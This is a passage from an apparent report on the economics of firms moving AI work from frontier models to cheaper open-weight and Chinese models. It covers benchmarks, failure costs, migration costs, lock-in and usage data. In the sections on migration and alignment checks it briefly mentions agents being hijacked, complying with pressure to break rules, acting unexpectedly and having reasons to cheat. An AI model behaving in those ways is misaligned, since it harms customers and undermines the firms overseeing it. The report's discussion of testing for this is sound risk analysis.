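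On this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a lag of only about two months. The CAISI test results below are for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
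|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking puzzles | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software faults | 74% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | olympiad and research science | 74% | 79% |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 96% | 99% |
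| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and more than 30 points behind on the other three. DeepSeek's technical report featured none of those three. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are not public, which makes it hard for a developer to train for them, deliberately or by accident. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI has the stronger case on the narrow question of which list of benchmarks better measures general ability.

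A buyer can still object to how CAISI combined the scores. It weighted five domains equally, though it measured two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, with only one benchmark each. V4 Pro did badly on both, and together they make up two-fifths of the total. The three mathematics benchmarks, where it nearly matched GPT-5.5, together make up one-fifth. A firm that has no use for hacking ability could reasonably weight the domains differently and get a shorter lag. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a sample of the tasks. It ran all the models in the same simple harness with fixed token budgets, which keeps the comparison even but may not resemble the set-up a firm would use. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for this reason.

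Estimates of the lag also go out of date quickly. In mid-June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the best open-weight models 44 points on its index, compared with 56 for the best closed model. A month later Kimi K3 scored 57, three points below Claude Fable 5. Quartz, summarising a July report by the broadcaster CNBC, said that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, put the lag of Chinese models at six to nine months. K3 was much closer than that on the index, but it also cost far more than the models most firms were switching to.

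### Why a firm rarely needs the best model

A firm wants to know whether a model can do its work, but a lag in months only shows which model is ahead. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points of ability triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. How much that raises its success rate depends on how hard the task is. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 98% of the time, GPT-5.5 would reach 99.8%, a difference of less than two points.

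Most tasks at firms are easy, unlike the hard tasks that benchmark builders prefer because they separate good models from very good ones. A customer who asks when a parcel will arrive needs a correct and polite answer, and once a model can give one reliably, more ability adds almost nothing. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* counts routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service among such tasks. In NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), Eugene Cheah, who runs the inference provider Featherless, says that many groups are content to stay one generation behind the frontier.

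Nobody has measured well how much of firms' work is this easy. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries. In *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026), Jerry Tang of Atlas Cloud, which sells access to many models, said that some Chinese models were 80% to 90% as powerful as the leading American ones at as little as a fifth of the price. Cheah and Tang sell open-weight models. Also, "90% as powerful" has no clear meaning for a buyer whose tasks either succeed or fail.

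Long tasks are an exception. Suppose a job takes an agent 50 steps, each as easy as the one that V4 Pro gets right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. V4 Pro would then finish 36% of the jobs and GPT-5.5 about 92%. The true gap is probably smaller, because real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. Still, two models that seem equal on single questions can differ greatly on long tasks. This fits what firms report. Tang said that closed models were still the best for heavy work such as coding, while open ones often excelled at simple, specialised tasks.

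### How rising bills changed firms' choices

Many firms used the best available model for everything until the bill became a problem in 2026. Bills rose partly because staff and software were using many more tokens. The newest models also cost more per token, as CNBC noted in a passage quoted in Human Progress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies*. Most public accounts of how firms responded are based on a few press reports and the firms' own statements.

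The dating app Tinder had one of the sharpest reported increases in AI spending. Its annual rate rose from about $1 million in January to $10 million in July, according to 이 (2026), *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서*, a Korean account of a Financial Times report from September 27, 2026. Tinder's chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, began moving some requests from non-technical users to open-weight models. A Chinese account, 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), adds that he considered frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. This suggests that most of Tinder's tasks need only a fixed level of capability, though it doesn't show that cheaper models could already do 90% of the work. Kuruvila said that if open-weight models caught up with those frontier models, there would be no reason to pay for expensive closed ones.

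AT&T, the American telecoms company, processes 45 billion tokens a day, according to the same report. At that volume, a price cut of $1 per million tokens would save about $16 million a year. AT&T ran about 40% of its AI work on open models in September and planned to reach 70% within a year. Earlier that month, Tan reported in the New York Times that the share had been 20% in May.

AT&T's reported savings vary. Andy Markus, the company's chief data and AI officer, told Tan that it was saving up to 80% compared with earlier in the year. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reports savings of up to 56% on coding and some other advanced tasks after AT&T began using model routers. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes this as a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, but the passage he quotes from The Information, a technology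 news site, gives 56% as an upper limit and only for some tasks. The passage also reports a 2% fall in quality, which is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the additional errors were.

AT&T studies Chinese models but, according to Markus, uses American open models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, which it customises for jobs such as transcribing calls. Google DeepMind received one of the three highest grades in the AI Safety Index, so a firm can cut its costs without turning to a developer that publishes little. However, outside tests of Gemma do not cover AT&T's customised version. AT&T is also keeping expensive models for harder work. It plans to hold employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat in the coming years, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*.

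Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that sells AI assistants for email and calendars, went further and moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June 2026. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told NPR that Anthropic had been the company's largest expense, above the payroll for more than two dozen employees, and that DeepSeek was "just 10x cheaper". He expected to save millions of dollars. The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*, citing CNBC, reports that an American company hosts the model in the United States, so Lindy's data does not go to DeepSeek, and that Crivello would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices. Lindy seems to have moved because of price, not a preference for open weights.

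The price of a model can determine whether a company that resells AI work makes money. Harvey sells AI tools to lawyers, and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service) fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). K3 was priced close to frontier models, so adapting the weights and choosing where to run them may have mattered more than K3's list price.

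Firms can save money by matching models to tasks, as Uber did. The company used up its annual AI budget in the first three months of 2026. Gergely reports that it then cut the cost of an average AI session by 52%, and that its total spending stayed flat from March while usage grew. Uber tests open and closed models on its own work every week, gives small sub-tasks to cheaper models and runs advanced models at medium effort by default. On one code-review task, its most expensive open-weight model cost $0.30, while closed frontier models cost between $0.50 and $2.50. Pinterest's chief executive reported a much larger gap, telling investors that open models cost the company less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed ones. But Pinterest had trained those models further on its own data, which takes engineers and computing power that a small firm may not have.

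These cases are better evidence that such savings are possible than that they are typical. A chief executive has good reason to tell investors about a successful cost cut but little reason to mention a failed one. NPR did find one founder who saw no point in switching, Jon Gordner of Comment.io, a new company making a document editor for programmers and AI agents. He said saving a few dollars was not worth it if his team then had to spend two or three weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. Gordner and Crivello may agree about the models and still choose differently, because mistakes are more expensive for one company than for the other.

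### The support desk's calculation

The cost of mistakes can be added to the cost of the model. Let c be what the firm pays for the model's work on one task, p the share of tasks the model completes correctly, and F the average cost of putting a failure right. The expected cost per task is then

c + (1 − p)F

Suppose the support desk's better-tested model costs $0.48 per task and succeeds 95% of the time, while the less-scrutinized model costs $0.10 and succeeds 92% of the time. This 4.8 to 1 cost ratio is the same as the one between Sol and GLM-5.2 in Taboga's table. When either model fails, an employee spends a few minutes sorting out the problem, which costs $5.

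The better-tested model costs $0.48 + 0.05 × $5 = $0.73 per task. The less-scrutinized one costs $0.10 + 0.08 × $5 = $0.50. On a million tasks a year, the firm would save $230,000, before the one-time cost of switching. It would pay $380,000 less for the models and $150,000 more for 30,000 additional failures.

The cheaper model is the worse choice only if a failure costs more than about $12.67, because its three extra failures per hundred tasks then cancel the $0.38 saved on each task. If a failure costs $5, the cheaper model's success rate could fall to 87.4% before the firm was worse off. A manager who saw these figures would reject the cheaper model only if they were quite pessimistic about its quality. For Gordner, whose failures take engineers weeks to repair, the cost of a failure, F, is so large that the price of the model hardly matters.

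The firm could do better still by using both models. Suppose that 80% of its tasks are simple and that both models get 98% of them right. To match the overall rates above, the better-tested model must get 83% of the hard tasks right and the cheaper one 68%. A router that sent simple tasks to the cheaper model and hard ones to the better-tested model would lower the average cost to about $0.43 and raise the annual saving to $304,000. A real firm would save somewhat less, because this assumes that the router costs nothing and always identifies hard tasks correctly. Even so, splitting the work is more attractive than switching completely, and it is roughly what AT&T and Uber have done.

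All of these calculations include only failures that the firm notices and pays to fix, so they leave out rare disasters and harm to other people. They also use the same cost per failure for every model. If the cheaper model's failures include a few invented refund policies or leaked customer records, its average F could be much higher than $5, and an ordinary trial would probably not reveal that.

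### Price cuts from well-tested developers

The saving also depends on what the firm is paying now. If the support desk's current supplier halved the price of its better-tested model to $0.24, that model would cost $0.49 per task in total, while the less-scrutinized one would still cost $0.50. The supplier would not have to match its rival's price of $0.10, because its own model fails less often.

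Price cuts of this size are common. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and it may not hold for office work. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a hard science exam. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews earlier studies, which found prices falling from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the method.

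The economist Alex Tabarrok concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models threaten the leading laboratories less than they appear to, because frontier developers also keep lowering the price of any given level of performance. At Epoch AI's average rate of price decline, a given score costs about 80% less after eight months. A model eight months behind can therefore be 80% cheaper than a flagship and still have no advantage over a new small model from a leading laboratory. CAISI's figures for early 2026 support Tabarrok's conclusion, because when CAISI compared V4 Pro with one such small model, GPT-5.4 mini, the saving was far below 80%. Much of what firms save by leaving a flagship comes from accepting older abilities, and some firms could have had the same saving without changing supplier.

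OpenAI sold this kind of model alongside its flagships in 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in July and cost roughly $0.21 per task, about a fifth of what Sol cost. A small model may not be as well tested as the developer's other models, but the buyer still gets a developer that publishes safety results and can be held to a contract. The leading developers also undercut each other on the price of their best models. In September, GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the index at about 40% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

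Developers of cheaper models have cut their prices too. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 came within a point of Luna's July score at about an eighth of the cost. But this ratio matters less as both prices fall, because the cost of a failure is mostly wages and does not fall with them. If both of the support desk's models became 13 times cheaper and neither improved, the better-tested one would be cheaper overall, at about $0.29 per task compared with $0.41 for the less-scrutinized one, nearly all of it for dealing with failures. The break-even cost of a failure, above which the more reliable model saves money, would drop from $12.67 to about $0.97.

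That effect holds only if the work stays the same. As tokens get cheaper, firms use more of them and give agents longer jobs, which is how Tinder's spending could rise tenfold while prices fell rapidly. On these longer jobs, the difference in model cost may again outweigh a difference in reliability.

It is also uncertain whether the leading laboratories will keep cutting prices. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which helps businesses manage spending, told NPR that he expected American developers to respond to Chinese competition on price or with good open models of their own. The analyst Nick Patience argues that open-weight models limit what the laboratories can charge even when customers don't switch to them (Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*). Gordner, who was less confident, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public and would have to show profits, and that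 their monthly subscriptions were heavily discounted to attract customers. If those discounts ended, he expected Comment.io to start evaluating Chinese and open-source models.

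## What it costs to change models

The support desk saves $230,000 a year only after it switches to the cheaper model. A switching cost is what a firm spends and risks when it moves work from one model to another. It can range from a few minutes of a programmer's time to months of work by several departments.

### The steps of a migration

To change models, someone first has to edit the address where a program sends its requests and the name of the model it asks for. The best measurements of the work involved come from migrations that customers had to make because developers retired old models. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied 3,933 code changes in open-source applications that had used retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. The median application that only sends prompts needed six new lines of code. Agents needed 63, and applications that search a firm's documents before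 answering needed 155. Applications built on a fine-tuned model, one trained further on the firm's own data, needed 693, because the tuning does not carry over to a new model. In a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, simple applications needed 7 lines and the other three kinds needed between 224 and 411. These counts do not include the time spent on testing and approvals.

Routers and other common interfaces make this step easy. They accept requests in one format and translate them for each model, so a programmer may only have to change the model's name. But just 3% of the migrations in Kim's data were in code that already used such an interface. Kim concludes that having one reduces the work, but the median migration needed 20 new lines in applications with one and 8 in those without, perhaps because larger applications are more likely to have one. Some big firms plan for switching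 from the start. JPMorgan built an internal portal for more than 200,000 employees that can move between outside models, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). A portal also saves some retraining, since staff keep the same screen when the model changes.

A firm may also have to rewrite its prompts, which programmers have often adjusted for months to suit one model. The software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first migration, then cut the time to a couple of weeks by running a fixed set of tests, rewriting only the prompts that failed, and repeating (*Prompt Migration*, 2025). It is hard to predict how much rewriting a firm will need. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy on a reasoning test by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one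 model raised another model's average score on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 cases and lowered it in 16. Prompts may often still work after a move, but a firm has to test them to find out.

The published case closest to the support desk comes from Verint, which sells customer-service software. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) explains how Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions in 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for call-centre staff. Eleven models passed an internal review of bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Verint then dropped OpenAI's two gpt-oss models because they could not reliably produce the output format its software reads. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar fault, but a few examples in the prompt fixed it. Verint compared the remaining models on correctness, style, speed and how often they declined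 to answer. It chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for jobs that involve files. Casey and colleagues expected equal or better quality at a lower price. Rewriting the old prompt for Nova 2 Lite brought no clear improvement.

An average score is not enough for this kind of testing. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. The average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions, with a success rate at least 20 points lower. A firm that upgrades to its current supplier's newer model therefore also needs to repeat the tests on its own tasks.

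Agents have made switching models more expensive. Taboga lists what a firm has to set up around an agent, including workflow integrations, permissions, credentials and access policies. Standard connectors such as the Model Context Protocol let different models use the same tools, but the firm still has to decide what the new model may do with them. Permissions that suited a cautious model may be too broad for one like Kimi K3, which Moonshot warns can act unexpectedly when an instruction is ambiguous. In a workflow with many steps, a small change in one answer can also disrupt every step after it.

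A firm that changes an agent's model in the middle of a task also loses the discount on cached input. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compares the cost of continuing a session on a DeepSeek model with the cost of moving it to a Qwen model. Moving cost about 13 times as much for a history of 10,000 tokens and about 26 times as much for 200,000. When neither model had the text cached, Qwen cost 44% to 47% less. A firm can avoid the extra cost by changing models between tasks.

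Security and legal staff then have to approve the change. This is quickest when the firm already uses a cloud company that offers both models, because much of the contract and data path stays the same, though data retention rules can differ between models. Employees also have to learn what the new model tends to get wrong. The people who fix failures at the support desk have learned where to look for the old model's mistakes, and some of that knowledge becomes useless.

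### The step that firms can skip

Another step is to check the new model's alignment, which ordinary quality tests don't cover. If a firm skips a step, what it notices afterward depends a good deal on which step it skipped.

| Step | What the firm is likely to notice if it skips the step |
|---|---|
| Change the connection | Requests to the old model stop working when its developer retires it |
| Rewrite prompts | Answers arrive in the wrong format or tone |
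| Re-run quality tests | Some tasks fail more often, and customers complain |
| Rebuild permissions and workflows | The agent can't finish its tasks |
| Re-approve security and data handling | An auditor or the legal department objects |
| Retrain staff | Repairs take longer |
| Re-check alignment | Usually nothing, until there is an incident |

Firms often test too little, even for quality. Only 4.5% of the migration messages Kim analysed mentioned an evaluation or a test suite, although some programmers may have run tests without saying so. Verint was much more careful, but none of the six steps in Casey and colleagues' procedure tests for hijacking or for behaviour under pressure. That omission is easier to defend for a system that gives staff written answers than for an agent that can issue refunds.

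Some evidence suggests that these properties change with the model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that an agent's rate of compliance under pressure differed by 3.3 percentage points between a GLM and a Gemma model. If 10,000 customers a year pressed the support desk's agent to break a rule, a gap of that size would mean 330 more lapses a year. A firm that changes models may also need to change its safeguards. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tested four models in 400 scenarios where an agent could use tools unsafely, and found that the most effective guardrails depended on the model.

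A careless firm therefore has a lower switching cost than a careful one, so it can move to a cheaper model sooner and for a smaller saving. If most firms behave this way, a disproportionate number of a less-scrutinized model's early customers will be firms that never checked it for problems, and their satisfaction will be weak evidence about its alignment.

### Going back

Switching costs discourage a firm from leaving its established supplier and, once it has moved to a cheaper one, from going back. Suppose the support desk plans one year ahead and a migration in either direction costs $150,000. It should switch only if it expects the cheaper model's additional risks to cost less than $80,000 a year, which is the $230,000 saving minus the cost of the move. Once it has switched, it should go back only if those risks cost more than $380,000, because it would lose the saving and pay for a second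 migration. If the risks actually cost $200,000, the firm would not have switched had it known, but staying is now cheaper than going back.

Returning to the old model may cost less than leaving it did if the firm kept its old prompts and tests. It may cost more if that model has been retired, because the firm may then have to migrate to a successor it has never tested. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, so the old model may be gone if a firm discovers a problem six months after switching. A firm that keeps both models in use through a router can move work between them more easily. Of the migrations in Kim's data that named a new model, 16% added a second supplier alongside the first and 8% replaced the first with another.

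### Whether customers stay because they are stuck

Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, conclude from a survey of executives at 100 large companies that switching costs are rising. They note that many OpenAI customers still use older models because these "work well enough". All three work for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Their sample was not random, and they give no figure for the cost of switching. In a16z's 2025 survey, one executive, quoted by SaaStr, said that all the company's prompts were tuned for OpenAI and that changing models could now take a lot of engineering time.

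Firms rarely changed suppliers. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders for Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. BigDATAwire reports that over the previous year, 11% of teams had changed supplier, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had done neither. These figures alone don't show whether the other 89% found it hard to switch or were content with their supplier.

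Usage records have the same problem. For *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped OpenRouter's users by the month they started using a model and counted how many were active in later months. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in month five. Later groups left much faster. For some models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, no group stayed in large numbers. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that the groups that stayed had found the first model able to do a job they needed done, built their systems around it and become locked in.

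Satisfaction with a model explains the pattern at least as well as the effort of switching. OpenRouter makes the connection to a model easy to change, so its users can switch with less effort than most firms. If that effort kept people from leaving, later users of the same model should have stayed too, unless they had built much less around it. The measure also counts anyone who comes back in a later month as retained, even if they moved most of their work elsewhere. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), which also uses OpenRouter data, notes that popular applications use several models at once, apparently because different models suit different jobs.

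Some groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again two or three months after they started. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tried alternatives and found DeepSeek a better fit. The records don't show why users returned, so a price change or an occasional project could also explain it. Either way, the cost of switching back did not stop them.

Kim's data are better evidence of inertia. Among applications that moved off a retired model, about 7% changed supplier, whether or not the programmer had reported a breakdown. Programmers whose applications broke probably didn't stay with their supplier because they were satisfied. Still, most programmers in the data could move to the same supplier's next model with a small edit, and they may have liked that model.

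### A theory of lock-in

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-period model of how a firm becomes attached to a supplier. In the first period, an established developer sets a price and decides how open to be. A firm then adapts the developer's AI model for its own customers and learns from using it. In the second period, a rival appears, and the firm either stays or switches. Openness here means anything a developer makes available that makes adaptation easier, such as documentation and tools as well as weights.

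The costs of adapting a model in the second period are

staying: cQ₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]

switching: cQ₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η_R)]

Q₁ and Q₂ are the quality of the firm's application in the first and second periods. In the model, quality also equals how much customers use the application. The parameter c sets the basic cost of adaptation, and k is the strength of learning, so kQ₁ is what the firm has gained from experience with the established model. η₁ and η₂ are the established developer's openness in the two periods, and η_R is the rival's. First-period openness helps the firm switch because published tools and methods are partly reusable with the rival's model.

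In the second period both developers charge the same low price and are as open as possible, so those terms cancel. The firm stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

If experience has made the firm 30% more efficient with the established model, and publications by that model's developer have made it 20% more efficient with the rival model, the firm stays with the established one. It switches if the two figures are reversed.

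The established developer can respond in three ways, depending on how much the customer learns from using its model. When learning is weak, the developer charges a high price, opens up fully and lets the customer leave later. When learning is stronger, it keeps the high price but restricts openness to make leaving harder. When learning is stronger still, it cuts its price so that the customer uses the model more and learns more, which lets the developer be more open without losing the customer. A cheap newcomer can also use low prices to keep customers, because whichever supplier a firm uses now is the established one when the next rival arrives.

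The result depends on the simplifying assumptions that the competing models are equally capable, a rival always offers a low price, and the firm decides how much to adapt to a model without considering how hard it will become to switch. The basic version also assumes that none of the firm's experience carries over to another model. When Xu and colleagues let some of it carry over, the developer has a harder time keeping the customer.

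The theoretical model does not include safety, but safety is easy to add. What a firm learns about how one AI model misbehaves applies mostly to that model, but the firm can reuse a good set of safety tests when it switches. When a developer publishes little about its model's behaviour, the model becomes more expensive to adopt for firms that check that behaviour, while firms that skip the check pay nothing extra at the time.

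### When the move pays for itself

Suppose the support desk's $150,000 covers every step except the alignment check. With savings of $230,000 a year, the switch pays for itself in about eight months. A thorough alignment check, with attempted hijackings, long tasks and situations where the agent has a reason to cheat, might cost another $200,000 and extend the payback period to about 18 months.

That is longer than many models stay current. Kim cites estimates that a model's life has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12, and Verint has had to replace models roughly every 12 months. If the support desk replaces the cheaper model after a year, it will have gained $80,000 if it skipped the check, or lost $120,000 if it did the check. A price cut by the established supplier could also wipe out the saving before then.

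This calculation somewhat overstates what switching costs the careful firm, because staying put costs money too. The established supplier will also retire its model, and the firm should test the replacement. If that test would have cost $100,000, the additional cost of switching falls to $250,000 and payback to about 13 months. The firm can also reuse many of its tests, so the next check should be cheaper. A model can also stay useful after it stops being current. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that customers kept using older versions of open-weight models after newer ones came out. A firm that runs downloaded weights itself can keep a model for as long as it likes.

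The size of the firm matters more than any of these adjustments, because savings grow with the number of tasks, while the costs of migrating and checking depend much less on it. At the support desk's saving of 23 cents per task, a firm needs about 650,000 tasks to recover the $150,000 cost of migrating within a year, and about 1.5 million to recover the $350,000 cost of migrating and checking. A firm with 10 million tasks a year would recover the full $350,000 in less than two months. Firms between the two thresholds, including the support desk, come out ahead in the first year only if they skip the check.

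## What the data show about which models firms use

Nobody has a full count of the models that firms use. Developers keep most of their usage records private, and companies that run downloaded models on their own machines don't report that use to anyone. Researchers rely instead on router traffic, payment records and surveys of executives. In 2026, router traffic seemed to show cheap open-weight models taking over the market, while payment records seemed to show that very few firms bought them. Both can be accurate because they count different things for different groups of buyers.

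### Tokens sent through routers

OpenRouter's traffic data are the longest public series on model use. Taboga used them to estimate how many tokens went each week to the closed models of four American developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Tokens to the four developers' closed models (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
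| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four developers' share of the platform's tokens barely moved in 2025, then fell by almost two-thirds in six months. Their token volume nearly tripled in those six months and grew almost fortyfold over the whole period, so they lost share only because the rest of the platform grew much faster. The other 77% of July's tokens went to a mix that includes Chinese models, American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, and models from smaller developers.

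Chinese models received 55% of the 210 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled in the week of November 2–8, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). It was the 28th week in a row that they had received more than American models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone took 53 trillion tokens, a quarter of the platform's traffic, so a single popular model can change these shares a great deal. When Aubakirova and colleagues studied traffic up to November 2025, open-weight models had about a third of it, and they concluded that the market had reached an equilibrium at roughly 30%, which lasted a few months at most.

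OpenRouter's users differ from typical firms. More than half of its usage comes from outside the United States, many users are individual developers, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that creative roleplay was very popular. US companies on the platform, a narrower group, sent Chinese models more than 30% of their tokens every week from February 2026, and 46% in the peak week. But even these companies had chosen a service that makes it easy to try many models. Firms with strict security rules often sign contracts directly with model developers, and OpenRouter has no record of that traffic.

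Two other companies publish data on traffic that is closer to ordinary business use. Vercel hosts websites and runs a router for the AI features in its customers' products. According to its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), open-weight models handled 29% of its tokens in June 2026, up from 11% in April, but accounted for less than 4% of spending. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in June, and that such models reached 62% of tokens on August 22. A few heavy users could therefore account for much of the rise.

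Databricks sells data and AI software to large companies. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that open-weight models' share of enterprise tokens in Databricks' index rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. This is the strongest sign that the shift has reached established companies as well as start-ups and hobbyists. However, the index covers only one vendor's data, and a few large customers may account for much of such a rapid increase.

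### What firms pay for

Ramp, a spending-management company, counts how many of its American business customers pay routers or inference providers ("model-serving platforms"). It treats this count as a rough proxy for the use of open-weight and Chinese models, because it can't see which models firms use through these platforms. Among businesses that bought any AI, the share paying for one of these platforms was 4.5% in January 2026, 5.8% in June, 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. The 6.4% figure comes from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Among all businesses on Ramp, the August share was 3.6%.

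The proxy can overstate or understate the use of open-weight models, and nobody knows which error is larger. Platforms also sell closed models, so some of these firms may use no open-weight model. Ramp warns that true adoption is probably lower for this reason. But the count also leaves out firms that get open-weight models from a large cloud company, run them on their own machines or buy software built on them.

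The firms that do pay for platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying business, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Nearly all of them (96.4%) also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They appear to have added cheaper models alongside the established ones, as AT&T and Uber did. Complete switches like Lindy's seem to be rare. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that firms buying AI for the first time still chose American developers.

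By October, 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. These figures count a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that spends millions. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two developers' revenue. If a few of those firms moved their bulk work to a cheaper model, the number of paying customers would hardly change, but the number of tokens could change greatly.

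Kharazian also found that customer-service teams' share of the AI spending Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian considers customer-service work a good candidate for cheaper and faster models.

Spending is an imperfect measure of how much firms use AI models. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that a firm's costs rise with prices even if it does nothing differently. Falling prices also hide growth in use. Ramp's average price per million tokens dropped from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early autumn, so a firm could use two-thirds more tokens for the same money.

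### What executives report

For the most detailed recent survey, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, the polling company Morning Consult questioned almost 400 decision-makers at US companies between September 8 and 26, 2026. Open models handled 19% of these companies' tokens, up from 11% a year earlier, but received 4% of their spending on models, down from 6%, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the firm's annual report on business use of AI. The average price of open models fell to about a third of its earlier level over that year, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, which explains how their share of tokens could rise while their share of spending fell.

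Chinese models received 89% of the money spent on open models, or less than 4% of all spending on models. Kimi received 61% of spending on open models, DeepSeek 15%, and Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model, 7%. Kimi leads partly because its models cost more. DeepSeek's are much cheaper, so it can lead in tokens, as it did on OpenRouter, while earning far less.

The rise looks smaller over a longer period. A mid-2025 Menlo survey found that open models' share of companies' AI workloads had fallen from 19% to 13% in six months, BigDATAwire reported. The September 2026 share may be little more than a return to the late-2024 level, although workloads and tokens are different units.

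Menlo, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, reports that Anthropic's share of companies' spending on direct model access rose from 40% to 55%. This result favors Menlo's own investment, but Ramp also shows Anthropic in first place. Menlo's total for a given year can also differ between editions. Menlo Ventures (2025) put companies' generative AI spending for 2025 at $37 billion, while the 2026 report gives $33 billion for that year, perhaps because it uses a narrower definition.

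Wang and colleagues at a16z, which has invested in both OpenRouter and OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies and found that over a third preferred closed models, a share that had risen since March 2024. Up to two-thirds had no such preference, so the survey does not show that large companies reject open models. It also came out in January 2026, before most of the shift in router traffic. By then, 81% of the companies were testing or using at least three model families, which makes it easier for them to send some work to a cheap model later.

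### How 46% and 6% can both be true

| Data | Source | Whose use | Unit | Latest figure |
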